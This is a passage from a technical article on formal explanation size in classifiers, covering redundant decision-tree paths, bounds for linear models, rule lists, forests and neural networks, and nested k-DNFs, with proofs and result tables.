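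Izza and colleagues found redundant paths even in trees from methods that search for the best possible small tree. In one such tree for tic-tac-toe, with depth 5, six of the eight paths are redundant, and 60% of the features on one path are superfluous. They also list 24 example trees from textbooks and surveys, each with at least one redundant path. One of these, a four-leaf tree from the 1984 book that introduced CART, has two redundant paths.

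### Do trees need explaining too?

Izza and colleagues conclude that if interpretability means having succinct explanations, "then decision trees ought not be deemed interpretable". They recommend computing an AXp for each decision instead of showing the path. Removing the superfluous tests from a path takes a tiny fraction of the training time, though finding the shortest AXp is harder. In *From Decision Trees to Explained Decision Sets*, Huang and Marques-Silva agree that trees must be explained, but note that running an explanation program is impractical for some uses, such as those where time or power is limited.

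The objection has little force, however, against the definition of Cooper and colleagues. If a path contains a superfluous test, the AXp is shorter than the path, so the depth is still an upper limit on the size of the shortest explanation. The examples in which a path is n times as long as necessary need trees of depth n, so no family of bounded depth contains them for every n. With a depth limit of six, a path can be at most six times as long as the shortest explanation, and the measurements suggest that the usual excess is much smaller.

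The depth may still be a poor estimate of the smallest k that works. The loan tree has depth four, but its classifier is 2-AXp-interpretable. For the any-ground lender, the depth is exactly the smallest k, because explaining a refusal takes all n features, even though the tree's approval paths are very redundant. Redundant paths therefore don't show that the depth is too high a limit for the whole classifier.

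The results do undermine the habit of reading a path as the reason for a decision. In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees (Extended Abstract)*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva discuss a published tree for diagnosing the most severe form of meningitis without invasive tests. One path to a positive diagnosis tests the patient's age, small bleeding spots on the skin, a stiff neck, vomiting and a variable called "zone". A doctor who read it would assume that the symptoms played a part. But the AXp consists of age and zone alone, because the tree gives this diagnosis to every patient over five in zone 0, with or without symptoms. The path is short, with only five tests, but the three superfluous ones hide what looks like a serious fault in the tree.

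### Numeric features

With yes/no features, there is no reason to test the same feature twice on a path, so the number of tests on the path equals the number of features tested. But a tree usually compares numeric features with thresholds, and one path may test whether age is below 60, then below 40, then below 30. If the answers are yes, yes and no, the three tests together give a condition on one feature, that age is at least 30 and below 40.

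The path argument still works if we count features instead of tests. For an input v and a tree that computes f,

C(f, v) ≤ distinct features on v's path ≤ tests on v's path ≤ depth.

A family of trees of any depth is therefore interpretable if no path tests more than k distinct features. The limit k applies to original features, not to yes/no features made from thresholds.

Izza and colleagues report an ITI tree that is 88 tests deep, but its dataset has only two features, so explaining a decision can never require more than two. In another ITI tree, for thyroid disease, they found a path of 40 tests with AXps of five or six features. Much of that difference must come from repeated tests of the same features, because the dataset has only 21.

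Counting a feature once is reasonable as long as the reader sees the combined condition and not the list of tests. A path may test a numeric feature many times, but those tests combine into at most one lower and one upper limit, so an explanation with three numeric features contains at most six numbers. The interval is also more informative than the applicant's own value, because "an age from 30 to 39 is enough" covers more cases than "an age of 34 is enough". Izza and colleagues define explanations of paths in terms of such conditions for this reason.

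### Training trees for short explanations

*Decision Trees with Short Explainable Rules* (Souza, Cicalese and colleagues, 2022) aims to minimise the number of distinct features when building a tree. It defines the *explanation size* of a leaf as the number of distinct features on the path to it. A tree's worst-case explanation size is the largest over all its leaves, and its average explanation size weights each leaf by the examples that reach it. Because the measure counts every feature on the path, including superfluous ones, it is still only an upper limit on the size of the shortest AXp.

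They illustrate the difference with two trees for a dataset on faults in electric drives, which have the same number of nodes and similar accuracy. The leaf that covers the most training examples in the CART tree requires conditions on three measurements. The corresponding leaf in their tree covers about as many examples, roughly 11,500, and requires only that one measurement lie between −0.01 and 0.03.

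One might expect a tree that uses few features to need many more tests. Souza and colleagues prove that the price is moderate. For any set of n training examples, some threshold tree classifies all of them correctly, has the smallest possible worst-case explanation size, and has depth at most

2d* + log₂ n,

where d* is the smallest possible depth. With 1,000 examples and d* = 5, for instance, a depth of about 20 is enough.

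The proof starts from trees whose tests have one branch for every value of a feature. Each test reveals the feature's exact value, so no path needs to test that feature again, and depth and explanation size are equal. Souza and colleagues take the best tree of this kind and replace each test with a small tree of threshold tests on the same feature. This adds tests but no new features. To limit the depth, they give shorter routes to branches that more examples take. If m examples reach a test and m′ of them take a certain branch, that branch gets a route of ⌈log₂(m/m′)⌉ + 1 threshold tests. Along any path, the logarithms add up to at most log₂ n, and the rounding and the extra 1 add at most two tests for each test in the original tree.

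No general method can do much better on both depth and explanation size at once. The paper constructs datasets where any tree that improves on this depth by a constant factor must have explanations larger than the optimum by a factor that grows with log n.

Finding the best tree is computationally hard, so the paper also gives an efficient algorithm, SER-DT. Its trees are within a factor of order log n of the optimum, where n is the number of examples. This holds for both depth and explanation size, in the worst case and on average. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a factor that grows more slowly with n. But this guarantee alone doesn't keep explanations short. For 10,000 examples, log₂ n is about 13, and an explanation 13 times longer than necessary would be useless to most readers.

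The experiments are therefore more informative about ordinary use. Souza and colleagues compared SER-DT with CART on 20 datasets, using ten random train-test splits of each. They stopped both methods at depth 6, so the guarantee, which assumes that the tree fits every training example, does not cover these trees. When choosing a test, SER-DT slightly favored features already on the path.

| Dataset | Accuracy, SER-DT / CART | Average explanation size, SER-DT / CART | Worst-case explanation size, SER-DT / CART |
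|---|---|---|---|
| credit card default | 82.0% / 81.9% | 1.45 / 4.29 | 4.5 / 6.0 |
| electric drives | 87.4% / 80.1% | 2.94 / 4.03 | 4.9 / 5.5 |
| letter recognition | 44.9% / 47.9% | 3.34 / 5.50 | 5.5 / 6.0 |
| banknotes | 97.6% / 98.1% | 2.44 / 2.55 | 3.8 / 3.4 |
| mean of all 20 | 82.3% / 82.2% | 2.93 / 3.97 | 4.69 / 5.19 |

The average explanation used about a quarter fewer features, and accuracy hardly changed overall. Accuracy differed by more than one percentage point on seven datasets, with SER-DT more accurate on three and CART on four. The comparison may be slightly biased toward SER-DT, because Souza and colleagues chose how strongly it favours repeated features after looking at test accuracy on the same 20 datasets.

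The definition of Cooper and colleagues depends only on the worst case, where the gain is just half a feature. On the credit card data, the average decision of the SER-DT trees uses one or two features, but some leaves still need four or five, and those leaves determine k.

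## Why do linear models, rule lists, random forests and neural networks fail, and when do they pass?

Cooper and colleagues call shallow decision trees "the only commonly used family" that meets their definition. They say that linear classifiers, decision lists, random forests and neural networks may all need a number of features that grows in proportion to n. They give no proof, but a single example proves it for each model. The examples also show what kind of limit would let each model meet the definition, and people already use some models with such a limit.

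### Linear models

A linear model adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. The simplest kind gives every feature the same weight. Suppose a lender asks n yes/no questions, with n odd, and approves anyone with more yes answers than no answers. If fewer than (n + 1)/2 of an approved applicant's answers are fixed, changing all the others to no puts the yes answers in the minority, so the fixed answers do not guarantee approval. Fixing (n + 1)/2 of her yes answers does guarantee it. The same argument works for refusals, so every decision needs exactly (n + 1)/2 features, which exceeds any fixed k once n is large enough.

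The any-ground lender is also a linear model, because it approves whenever the features sum to at least 1. Each of its approvals has a one-feature explanation, whereas under majority rule no applicant gets a short explanation.

Even so, majority is the best case among linear models that depend on the same number of features. Suppose a linear model depends on m features. We can assume all the weights are positive, since we can replace any feature that has a negative weight with its negation. Let z be the feature with the smallest weight. Because the model depends on z, it refuses some applicant without z but approves the same applicant with z. Let s be the number of other features this applicant has.

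- With z, the applicant has s + 1 yes answers. Losing any of them costs at least as much as losing z, so the explanation of the approval must contain all s + 1.
- Without z, the applicant has m − s no answers. Changing any of them to yes adds at least as much as z would, so the explanation of the refusal must contain all m − s.

These two numbers add up to m + 1, so one of them is at least (m + 1)/2. No linear model that depends on m features can do better than majority.

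A linear model with at most m nonzero weights never needs more than m features to explain a prediction, because features with zero weight don't affect the weighted sum. These models therefore form an interpretable family, with an explanation size limit of k = m.

For a single decision by a linear model, we can find the exact number of features in a smallest AXp by ranking the features. Suppose a lender gives 3 points for an income, 2 for a guarantor and 1 for a home, subtracts 2 for an unpaid debt, and approves at 3 points. If we know nothing about an applicant, Mara, her lowest possible total is −2, which is 5 points short. Her answers raise this minimum by 3 points for *income*, 2 for *debt* (she has none), 2 for *guarantor* and 0 for *home*. Taking the largest gains first, we reach the threshold with two features, *income* and either *debt* or *guarantor*. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt*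 (Fernandes and Rocha, 2026) proves that this procedure always finds a smallest AXp. It works because no set of j features can raise the minimum by more than the j largest gains combined.

Fernandes and Rocha study linear models that can abstain and pass a case to a person. An explanation of an abstention has to keep the total from both rising and falling too far, and in their experiments these explanations tended to be larger. In the majority example, if n is even and the lender refers an applicant to a clerk only when the answers are tied, the explanation needs all n answers, because changing any one of them breaks the tie.

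Several other familiar models fail for the same reason. Naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent within each class, becomes a linear model when one takes logarithms of its probabilities (Chubarian, Joyce and Turán, 2025, *Polynomial Threshold Functions of Bounded Tree-Width*). Generalised additive models, which replace each weighted feature with a curve, include logistic regression as a special case. The classifier of House votes that Shih and colleagues examined needed at least nine of 16 votes for every decision, about as many as a majority vote would need.

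### Rule lists

A rule list, or decision list, goes through if-then rules in order and applies the first one whose conditions are true. Consider this list:

```
if x₁ then refuse
else if x₂ then refuse
...
else if xₙ then refuse
else approve
```

Each rule has only one condition, but the list approves an applicant only if all n conditions are false. If an explanation of the approval left out a feature, the rule that tests that feature could still apply, so the explanation needs all n features.

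Limiting the number of rules without limiting their width doesn't help, because a single rule can have n conditions. Limiting both does. Suppose a list has r rules with at most w conditions each, followed by a default class. If the third rule decides a case, it is enough to fix that rule's conditions and one false condition from each of the two rules before it. In general, the explanation needs at most w features for the rule that applies and one for each earlier rule, which makes at most

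w + r − 1.

If no rule applies and the list returns its default, one false condition from each of the r rules is enough to explain the prediction. For example, explaining a prediction from a list of five rules with two conditions each never takes more than six features, although the list may use ten. The limit cannot be lower in general, since the list above has w = 1 and r = n and needs all n features.

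### Random forests and boosted trees

A random forest consists of many trees, each trained on a different sample of the data, and outputs the class with the most votes. A forest of shallow trees does not have the same guarantee as a single shallow tree. For example, if each of n trees tests a single, different feature and votes for class 1 when that feature is 1, the forest computes majority. Its explanations then need (n + 1)/2 features, even though every tree has depth one.

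Forests can compute any function of yes/no features. Izza and Marques-Silva (2021) show in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* how to turn any DNF into a forest. For a DNF with q terms, they build one tree per term, which votes for class 1 exactly when the term is true, and add q − 1 trees that always vote for class 1. If at least one term is true, class 1 gets at least q of the 2q − 1 votes. If none is true, it gets only q − 1 and loses.

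A limit on the number of trees is not enough by itself either, because one tree of unlimited depth is already a forest. With both limits, forests pass. Suppose there are two classes and t trees of depth at most d, with t odd. At least (t + 1)/2 trees vote for the winning class. Choose (t + 1)/2 of them and fix the features on the paths that the input takes through them. These trees will then vote the same way whatever the other features are, so the decision stands. The explanation needs at most

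d(t + 1)/2

features. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) encodes explanations based on half the trees in this way, under the name "majority explanations".

For 101 trees of depth 4, the limit is 51 × 4 = 204 features, and some forests need that many. Suppose each tree approves only if four features are all 1, and no two trees share a feature. An applicant whose 404 features are all 1 then needs an explanation of 204 features, because with fewer, at most 50 trees would be certain to approve. The family meets the definition, but a k of 204 is too large to be useful to a reader.

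Limiting the size of the trees and limiting their number affect the difficulty of computing explanations differently. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) find in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* that the computation remains intractable when the trees have constant size but their number is unlimited. Fixing the number of trees makes most of the kinds of explanation they study computable in polynomial time, though not the smallest sufficient set of features, which is hard to find even for one tree. They therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones. The limit on explanation size doesn't favor either, because it depends on the depth multiplied by the number of trees in a majority. It is 24 features both for five trees of depth 8 (3 × 8) and for 15 trees of depth 3 (8 × 3).

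Trained forests need far fewer than 204 features, mainly because most datasets have far fewer. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles*, report average sizes for forests of 100 trees, with depths from 3 to 6, on 31 datasets. The AXp figures come from the 2021 paper by Izza and Marques-Silva, and the CXp figures are new. Some examples:

| Dataset | Features | Accuracy | Average AXp size | Average CXp size |
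|---|---|---|---|---|
| banknote | 4 | 97% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| heart-c | 13 | 85% | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| ann-thyroid | 21 | 98% | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| wdbc | 30 | 96% | 12.0 | 4.6 |
| ionosphere | 34 | 87% | 22.1 | 6.0 |
| spambase | 57 | 92% | 18.2 | 3.8 |
| sonar | 60 | 88% | 36.0 | 7.0 |
| karhunen | 64 | 91% | 35.2 | 10.6 |

On 15 of the 31 datasets, the average AXp has at most six features, the largest k that Cooper and colleagues use in their experiments. But all of these datasets except ann-thyroid have at most 13 features in total. Of the 14 datasets with at least 20 features, 13 have an average above ten. Explanations of forests thus tend to get longer as the number of features grows, as the majority example suggests, though ann-thyroid is an exception.

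These AXps are minimal but not always the shortest, so the averages could be somewhat too high. The averages also give little information about the worst input, which determines k.

The CXps are much shorter, averaging 3 features for these forests, and 1.79 when Izza and colleagues searched for the smallest CXp instead of any minimal one. A lender using a forest could therefore usually give a refused applicant one or two changes that would reverse the decision, even where guaranteeing the refusal takes dozens of features.

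In boosted trees, each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, and the trees contribute scores instead of the equal votes used in a forest. One tree's score can outweigh those of many others, so agreement among half the trees doesn't guarantee the prediction. The features on the input's paths through all the trees are always enough to explain it, which means at most dt features for t trees of depth d.

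Individual decisions can still have very short explanations. Izza and colleagues give the example of a small boosted model, with six trees of depth at most two, that classifies irises into three species. For one flower, a petal length of 1.4 is enough to guarantee that the model predicts setosa. At that length, the setosa score is always 0.72, the versicolor score is at most 0.64, and the virginica score is always −0.42. For full-sized boosted models, with 50 trees per class, they report that CXps average 1.88 features. The smallest CXps average 1.52 features, and none of those has more than seven.

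### Neural networks

A neural network with a single unit is a linear model, so majority is enough to show that networks fail. With one hidden layer they can also compute parity, for which every explanation needs all n features. Let the hidden unit hᵢ output 1 if at least i of the n features are 1, and otherwise 0. Let the network's output be

1 − h₁ + h₂ − h₃ + … ± hₙ.

If c features are 1, the first c hidden units output 1 and the rest output 0. The total is then 1 if c is even and 0 if c is odd.

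Limiting the number of layers or units in a neural network does not keep its explanations small, because a single unit can take every feature as input. Limiting the number of features the network uses would work, as it would for any model, but people often choose neural networks because their data have many inputs, as images do.

Published explanation sizes for neural networks often rest on a weaker guarantee than that of an AXp. *Slice and Explain* (2026) computes full AXps, which hold for every value in the range of each remaining feature. The explanations in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) guarantee the decision only for inputs within a fixed distance of the original one. A set of features that forces the decision everywhere also forces it nearby, so the smallest local explanation is never larger than the smallest AXp and may be much smaller. A short local explanation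 therefore does not show that a network meets the limit.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) reports smaller explanations than an earlier method, VeriX+, on medium-sized and large networks. Finding shorter explanations does not change the size of the shortest one that exists.

### Which limits count as part of the family?

Decision trees without a depth limit also fail, since they can compute the any-ground lender's rule for every n. Cooper and colleagues therefore compare size-limited trees with other models that have no limit. Each of the other models also passes when given a suitable limit.

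For yes/no features, the bound of kᵏ⁺¹ relevant features implies that a family qualifies exactly when some constant limits the number of features that each member depends on. So the question of which common models qualify is really about whether people commonly use them with a limit of this kind. (With numeric features, a family can qualify without such a limit. A tree can divide one measurement into many ranges and test a different second feature in each, so that every decision needs only two features while the tree as a whole uses many.)

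Scoring systems are the clearest counterexample to the claim that only shallow decision trees are interpretable. They are linear models with a few small whole-number weights, which a doctor can add up at the bedside. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (2025) describes them as widely used in medicine and criminal justice, and trains them with a hard limit on the number of nonzero weights. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) counts them among the easiest models to understand and discusses Berk Ustun and Cynthia Rudin's methods for learning them. Scoring systems with at most ten nonzero weights form an interpretable family with k = 10. Rule lists also qualify if both the number and the width of the rules are limited.

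Some methods penalise extra features instead of forbidding them. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026), for instance, adds a penalty for nonzero weights to the quantity it minimises. A penalty can amount to a hard limit. Suppose a method minimises the share of training errors plus a penalty c for each nonzero weight. A model with no nonzero weights that always predicts the more common class has a total of at most 1/2, so the best model cannot have more than 1/(2c) nonzero weights. With c = 0.01, that is 50. The limit holds only if the method finds a model whose total is no higher than this constant model's, and only if c stays fixed as the number of features grows.

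One can also limit the number of features and allow any form of model. *Interpretable classifiers for tabular data via feature selection and discretization* (Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues, 2024) selects at most ten yes/no features and computes the formula over them that makes the fewest errors on the training data. These formulas qualify with k = 10, and many qualify with a much smaller k. On a colon dataset with 5,997 yes/no attributes, the method usually produced a formula of the form p₁ ∨ p₂, which never needs more than two features to explain a decision. The method's accuracy was 80.6%, compared with 83.9% for random forests and 72.6% for XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees. On road safety data, the restriction lowered accuracy more. A formula with five features reached 73.2%, while the forests and boosted trees averaged 83.2%.

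There is still something special about trees, which shows when we hold the explanation size fixed. Suppose that no explanation may have more than four features. By the limits derived above, a model can then use this many features in total:

| Model | Features in the whole model |
|---|---|
| one tree of depth 4 | up to 15 |
| majority vote of three trees of depth 2 | up to 9 |
| linear model | up to 7 |
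| list of three rules with two conditions each | up to 6 |

If explanations can have at most six features, a tree can use 63 features but a linear model only 11. A tree can test different features for different kinds of applicant, so each path can be short even if the whole tree uses many. A linear model applies the same weights to everyone, and its explanations stay short only if the whole model is small.

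This advantage over the other common models is a better argument for trees than the claim that they are the only common family to qualify. That claim is true only if we treat a depth limit as part of a decision tree but don't treat a limit on the number of weights or rules as part of a scoring system or a rule list. In their conclusion, Cooper and colleagues more cautiously call trees of depth k "the most well-known example" of a family that satisfies the definition.

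## Which less familiar classifiers also satisfy the limit?

Two features are always enough to explain a decision by the loan classifier, but no tree of depth two computes it. Such a tree tests at most three features, and the lender's rule depends on four. Cooper and colleagues wanted to know which other classifiers have explanations of at most k features without being trees of depth k, and whether any of them could compete with trees.

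### Three simple constructions

Any function that uses only k of the n features in the data satisfies the limit, no matter which k it uses. Decision trees of depth k can also compute all of these functions.

An OR of at most k terms, each with at most k literals, also qualifies. As with the loan classifier, a true term explains an approval, and one false literal from each term explains a refusal. If no two terms share a feature, the classifier can use up to k² features. A lender with four grounds for approval and four conditions for each looks at 16 features but can explain any decision with four of them.

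The third construction is a majority vote over 2k − 1 features. Each explanation needs exactly k features, which is just over half. With five features, for example, any three that agree explain the result, whichever way it went. As a DNF, this classifier has one term for every group of k features, so it has 10 terms for k = 3 and 35 for k = 4. A classifier can therefore have far more than k terms and still meet the limit, provided the terms overlap enough.

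### The complete list for k = 2

For k = 1, the only qualifying classifiers are the two constants and those that copy or negate a single feature. If either of two features were enough for approval, explaining a refusal would require both.

For k = 2 there is also a complete list, which Cooper and colleagues derive from Carbonnel, Cooper and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Tractable Explaining of Multivariate Decision Trees*. A classifier is 2-AXp-interpretable if and only if it has one of the following forms, where a, b, c and d are literals, not necessarily different ones:

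| Form | As an OR of terms | As an AND of clauses |
|---|---|---|
| two pairs | (a ∧ b) ∨ (c ∧ d) | (a ∨ c) ∧ (a ∨ d) ∧ (b ∨ c) ∧ (b ∨ d) |
| chain | (a ∧ b) ∨ (b ∧ c) ∨ (c ∧ d) | (a ∨ c) ∧ (b ∨ c) ∧ (b ∨ d) |
| ring | (a ∧ b) ∨ (b ∧ c) ∨ (c ∧ d) ∨ (d ∧ a) | (a ∨ c) ∧ (b ∨ d) |

The names come from drawing each literal as a point and each term as a line between two points. The loan classifier is two pairs. Its complement, with the four reasons for refusal, is a ring, while the complement of a chain is another chain.

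Repeating literals produces many familiar functions. Setting d = a turns the chain into the majority of three features. A tree that tests x first, and then b or c depending on the answer, computes (x ∧ b) ∨ (¬x ∧ c), which has the form of two pairs. No vote among four features is on the list, whatever the threshold. With "at least two of four", for example, explaining a refusal takes three features.

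No classifier on the list depends on more than four features. The general bound of kᵏ⁺¹ relevant features allows eight for k = 2, so it is far from exact here.

The list is complete, and the proof is short. If κ is 2-AXp-interpretable, it is both an OR of two-literal terms and an AND of two-literal clauses (a single literal a counts as a ∧ a or a ∨ a). Every term must share a literal with every clause, because otherwise some input would make the term true and the clause false, and κ would have to be both 1 and 0.

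Suppose first that two of the terms, a ∧ b and c ∧ d, share no literal. Each clause then contains one of a and b and one of c and d, so only four clauses are possible: a ∨ c, a ∨ d, b ∨ c and b ∨ d. If κ uses all four, it consists of two pairs. Any three give a chain. Two clauses that share no literal give a ring, and two that share one, such as (a ∨ c) ∧ (a ∨ d), give a ∨ (c ∧ d), which is two pairs with b = a. A single clause is also a case of two pairs.

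If every two terms share a literal, then either the terms are a ∧ b, b ∧ c and c ∧ a, which together give the majority function of a, b and c, or they all contain the same literal a. In the second case κ is a ∧ (b₁ ∨ b₂ ∨ …). Someone who has a but none of the bᵢ is refused, and two features can explain the refusal only if there are at most two bᵢ, so this is again a case of two pairs.

Carbonnel and colleagues found this list while studying multivariate decision trees, whose nodes may test a condition on several features at once. They wanted to know which conditions make an AXp easy to compute, and the list is one of their answers. If all the tests in a tree of depth d come from the list, an explanation never needs more than 2d features, because two features are enough to guarantee the outcome of each test on the path.

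*Explaining Multivariate Decision Trees* (Carbonnel, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a tree trained on car-buying data. The tree first rejects any car that has room for fewer than three people or is less than medium safe. It then accepts the car if the purchase price or the maintenance cost is below "high". The tree has two tests of two features each, so an explanation needs at most four features. The rule is also an OR of two terms with three literals each (enough room, safe enough, and one of the two costs below "high"), so three features are enough. On average, multivariate trees of this depth were about 1% more accurate on the test data than ordinary trees of depth three.

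### A condition that covers larger k

Cooper and colleagues have no such list for larger k. They give a condition on a k-DNF that guarantees its complement is also a k-DNF.

A refused applicant makes at least one literal false in every term. A *hitting set* of a DNF is a set of literals that contains at least one literal from each term. (Cooper and colleagues call this a "transversal".) A hitting set is minimal if removing any literal from it leaves some term with no literal in the set. Negating the literals in each minimal hitting set and joining them by "and" gives the terms of a DNF for the complement, which are then joined by "or".

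The loan classifier has the terms *income* ∧ ¬*debt* and *guarantor* ∧ *home*. One of its minimal hitting sets is {¬*debt*, *home*}, and negating both literals gives *debt* ∧ ¬*home*, one of the lender's four reasons for refusal. Sometimes a minimal hitting set contains both a feature and its negation. In the rule g for companies and private borrowers, {x, ¬x} hits both terms. Negating its literals gives ¬x ∧ x, which is never true, so we can delete that term.

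A k-DNF is therefore k-AXp-interpretable if none of its minimal hitting sets has more than k literals. To bound their size without listing them all, Cooper and colleagues draw a graph with one point for each literal and one for each term, and a line from each literal to every term that contains it. A *matching* is a set of lines that share no endpoints, so it pairs some literals with some terms. The matching is *induced* if the graph has no other lines between the paired points, which means that each paired literal occurs in its own partner term and in none of the other partner terms.

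**Lemma.** If the graph of a k-DNF has no induced matching with more than k lines, the classifier is k-AXp-interpretable.

To prove it, suppose that some minimal hitting set T has q literals, with q greater than k. Since T is minimal, each literal ℓ in T appears in some term that contains no other literal of T. Pairing each ℓ with such a term gives an induced matching with q lines. If the graph has no induced matching with more than k lines, T cannot exist, so every minimal hitting set has at most k literals and the complement is a k-DNF.

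The first two of the simple constructions can be written as formulas that satisfy the condition. A DNF with at most k terms satisfies it because each line of a matching uses a different term. For functions of k features, the table construction below supplies a suitable formula. For majority, suppose the DNF for 2k − 1 features has an induced matching with q lines. Each term in the matching contains exactly one of the q matched literals, so its other k − 1 literals must come from the remaining 2k − 1 − q features, and q is therefore at most k. The lender's rule of approving anyone who meets at least one of n grounds fails the condition, as it should, because its n one-literal terms form an induced matching of size n.

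The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Here is a tree of depth three written as a DNF, with one term for each path to approval:

f = (x ∧ y ∧ z₁) ∨ (x ∧ ¬y ∧ z₂) ∨ (¬x ∧ w ∧ z₃) ∨ (¬x ∧ ¬w ∧ z₄)

Each z occurs in only one term, so pairing each z with its term gives an induced matching of size four, even though f is 3-AXp-interpretable. Rewriting f as a different 3-DNF does not remove this matching, because every 3-DNF for f must contain these four terms. Each term is the only explanation for some approved input.

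If z₁, z₂, z₃ and z₄ are all 0, the hitting set {z₁, z₂, z₃, z₄} is a four-feature AXp of the refusal. The definition allows this because the path through the tree gives a shorter explanation of the same refusal, such as {x, y, z₁}. But the condition on matchings rules out any long AXp of a refusal, because every AXp of a refusal corresponds to a minimal hitting set.

### Nested k-DNFs

The lemma is useful for checking a formula but gives little help in writing one, so Cooper and colleagues define a smaller family with an explicit recipe. It starts from a table with k rows and k columns, filled with literals that may appear more than once. Each term takes some number of entries, possibly zero, from each row, starting from the left, with at most k entries in total. A *nested k-DNF* is an OR of any number of terms formed this way from one table.

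Let ℓᵢⱼ be the entry in row i and column j. A term is specified by nonnegative integers r₁, …, rₖ whose sum is at most k, and it is the conjunction of all ℓᵢⱼ with j ≤ rᵢ.

For k = 2, take the table

```
a   b
c   d
```

The possible terms with two literals are a ∧ b (both from the first row), a ∧ c (one from each row) and c ∧ d (both from the second row). The terms a and c are also possible, as is the empty term, which is always true. The terms b ∧ c, a ∧ d and b ∧ d are impossible because b can only appear together with a, and d only with c.

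Joining the three two-literal terms gives

κ = (a ∧ b) ∨ (a ∧ c) ∨ (c ∧ d)

Its minimal hitting sets are {a, c}, {a, d} and {b, c}. The set {b, d} isn't one of them, because it misses a ∧ c. The complement is therefore

¬κ = (¬a ∧ ¬c) ∨ (¬a ∧ ¬d) ∨ (¬b ∧ ¬c)

Suppose a stands for a steady income, b for no unpaid debt, c for a guarantor and d for a home. Then κ is the old loan rule with a third ground for approval, having both an income and a guarantor. The lender still refuses Tomas, who has an income and an unpaid debt but no guarantor or home. His refusal had two explanations under the old rule, but now only {debt, guarantor} is left. The other, {debt, home}, no longer guarantees refusal, because someone with an unpaid debt and no home could now get the loan with an income and a guarantor.

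Each term of ¬κ contains at most one literal from each row of the table. Every term of κ that contains b also contains a, so adding b to a hitting set that already contains a hits no new terms. With k rows, each term of ¬κ therefore has at most k literals.

The general proof uses the lemma and also covers tables in which a literal appears more than once. Suppose the graph of a nested k-DNF had an induced matching with k + 1 lines. Each line pairs a literal with a term that takes the literal from some row. There are only k rows, so by the pigeonhole principle two of the lines must use the same row. Of their two terms, the one that takes more entries from that row (or either, if they take equally many) includes both literals. But in an induced matching, no term contains the literal of another line. So there is no such matching, and every nested k-DNF is k-AXp-interpretable.

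The recipe also gives a learning program two specific things to search for, a table and a choice of terms. Bousdira, Cooper and Hurault (2026) use a logic solver for this search in *Formally Correct Search for Interpretable DNFs*.

### What fits into a table

Any k-DNF with at most k terms is nested. We can show this by writing each term in its own row, repeating a literal if the term is too short, and taking whole rows. Some of these classifiers require decision trees of depth k².

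Nested k-DNFs can also express every function of k features, which is less obvious because the table restricts which literals can occur together. For k = 3, Cooper and colleagues use this table:

```
x₁   ¬x₂   ¬x₃
x₂   ¬x₃   ¬x₁
x₃   ¬x₁   ¬x₂
```

Each row starts with a feature and continues with the negations of the features that follow it, going back to x₁ after x₃. For each feature that is 1 in an approved input, the term includes that feature and the negated features after it in its row, stopping before the next feature that is 1. For example, if x₁ and x₃ are 1 and x₂ is 0, the term is x₁ ∧ ¬x₂ from the first row together with x₃ from the third. If only x₂ is 1, the term is the whole second row, and if all three features are 1, it is the first entry of each row.

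Every row starts with an unnegated feature, so the only input without a term is the one where every feature is 0. That input needs no term if the classifier rejects it. If the classifier rejects some other input instead, we can swap features for their negations until that input becomes the all-zero one. If it rejects no input, the empty term expresses it. A nested k-DNF with large enough k can therefore fit any training data in which identical cases always have the same class.

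Unlike trees of depth k, nested k-DNFs are not closed under complement. The loan rule (a ∧ b) ∨ (c ∧ d) is a nested 2-DNF, but its complement is not. The complement has four two-literal terms, which form a ring. All four are needed because each is the only explanation of some refusal, but a 2-by-2 table provides only three two-literal terms. The chain (a ∧ b) ∨ (b ∧ c) ∨ (c ∧ d) does fit, with the rows (b, a) and (c, d). So for k = 2, every qualifying classifier is a nested 2-DNF or the complement of one.

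This is no longer true for k = 3. The tree f above has an induced matching of size four, so it is not a nested 3-DNF. Its complement isn't one either, because it has the same structure with each z negated. The majority of five features is another exception. It satisfies the condition on matchings, but Cooper and colleagues prove that the majority of 2k − 1 features is not a nested k-DNF for any k ≥ 3.

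The argument for five features starts from the fact that a 3-DNF for majority must contain all ten terms with three features. Every term uses at least one entry from the first column. If three features were missing from that column, the table could not produce the term made up of those three, so at most two can be missing. The column has only three places, so it contains three different features, say x₁, x₂ and x₃, and leaves out x₄ and x₅.

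The term x₁ ∧ x₄ ∧ x₅ has only one feature in the first column, so all three of its features must come from the row that starts with x₁. That row is therefore x₁ followed by x₄ and x₅ in some order. By the same argument, the rows that start with x₂ and x₃ also continue with x₄ and x₅ in some order, so two of the three rows must have the same second entry. If, for example, x₄ comes second in the rows of x₁ and x₂, the table cannot produce x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ x₅, because taking x₅ from either of these rows requires taking x₄ as well, and taking it from the remaining row requires taking x₃. This obstacle does not arise for k = 2, where the rows (a, c) and (b, c) produce the majority of a, b and c.

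Taking the complement of the majority function doesn't help either, because the complement is also a majority vote, among the negated features. Cooper and colleagues say that the asymmetry between the classes and the cap of k² literals come from how they defined the family, and they see no fundamental obstacle to a more general family.

### Are there more nested k-DNFs than trees?

Cooper and colleagues also compare the two families by counting the classifiers in each. A tree of depth k has at most 2ᵏ − 1 tests, each on one of n features, and 2ᵏ leaves, each with one of two classes. The trees can therefore express at most

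n^(2ᵏ − 1) · 2^(2ᵏ)

different functions. For nested k-DNFs, they fix a single table of k² different features, none of them negated, and count the terms with exactly k literals. The number of such terms is the number of ways to choose k − 1 things out of 2k − 1, which is 35 for k = 4. A formula may include or omit each of them, and every selection gives a different classifier, so 35 terms already yield 2³⁵ classifiers.

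Comparing the two numbers, they conclude that nested k-DNFs outnumber trees of depth k if k is at least 4 and

k² ≤ n ≤ 2^(2ᵏ⁻¹/k − 1).

They summarise this by saying that nested k-DNFs involve fewer features than trees but allow a greater variety of dependencies between them. Working out the numbers shows how little the theorem covers for small k:

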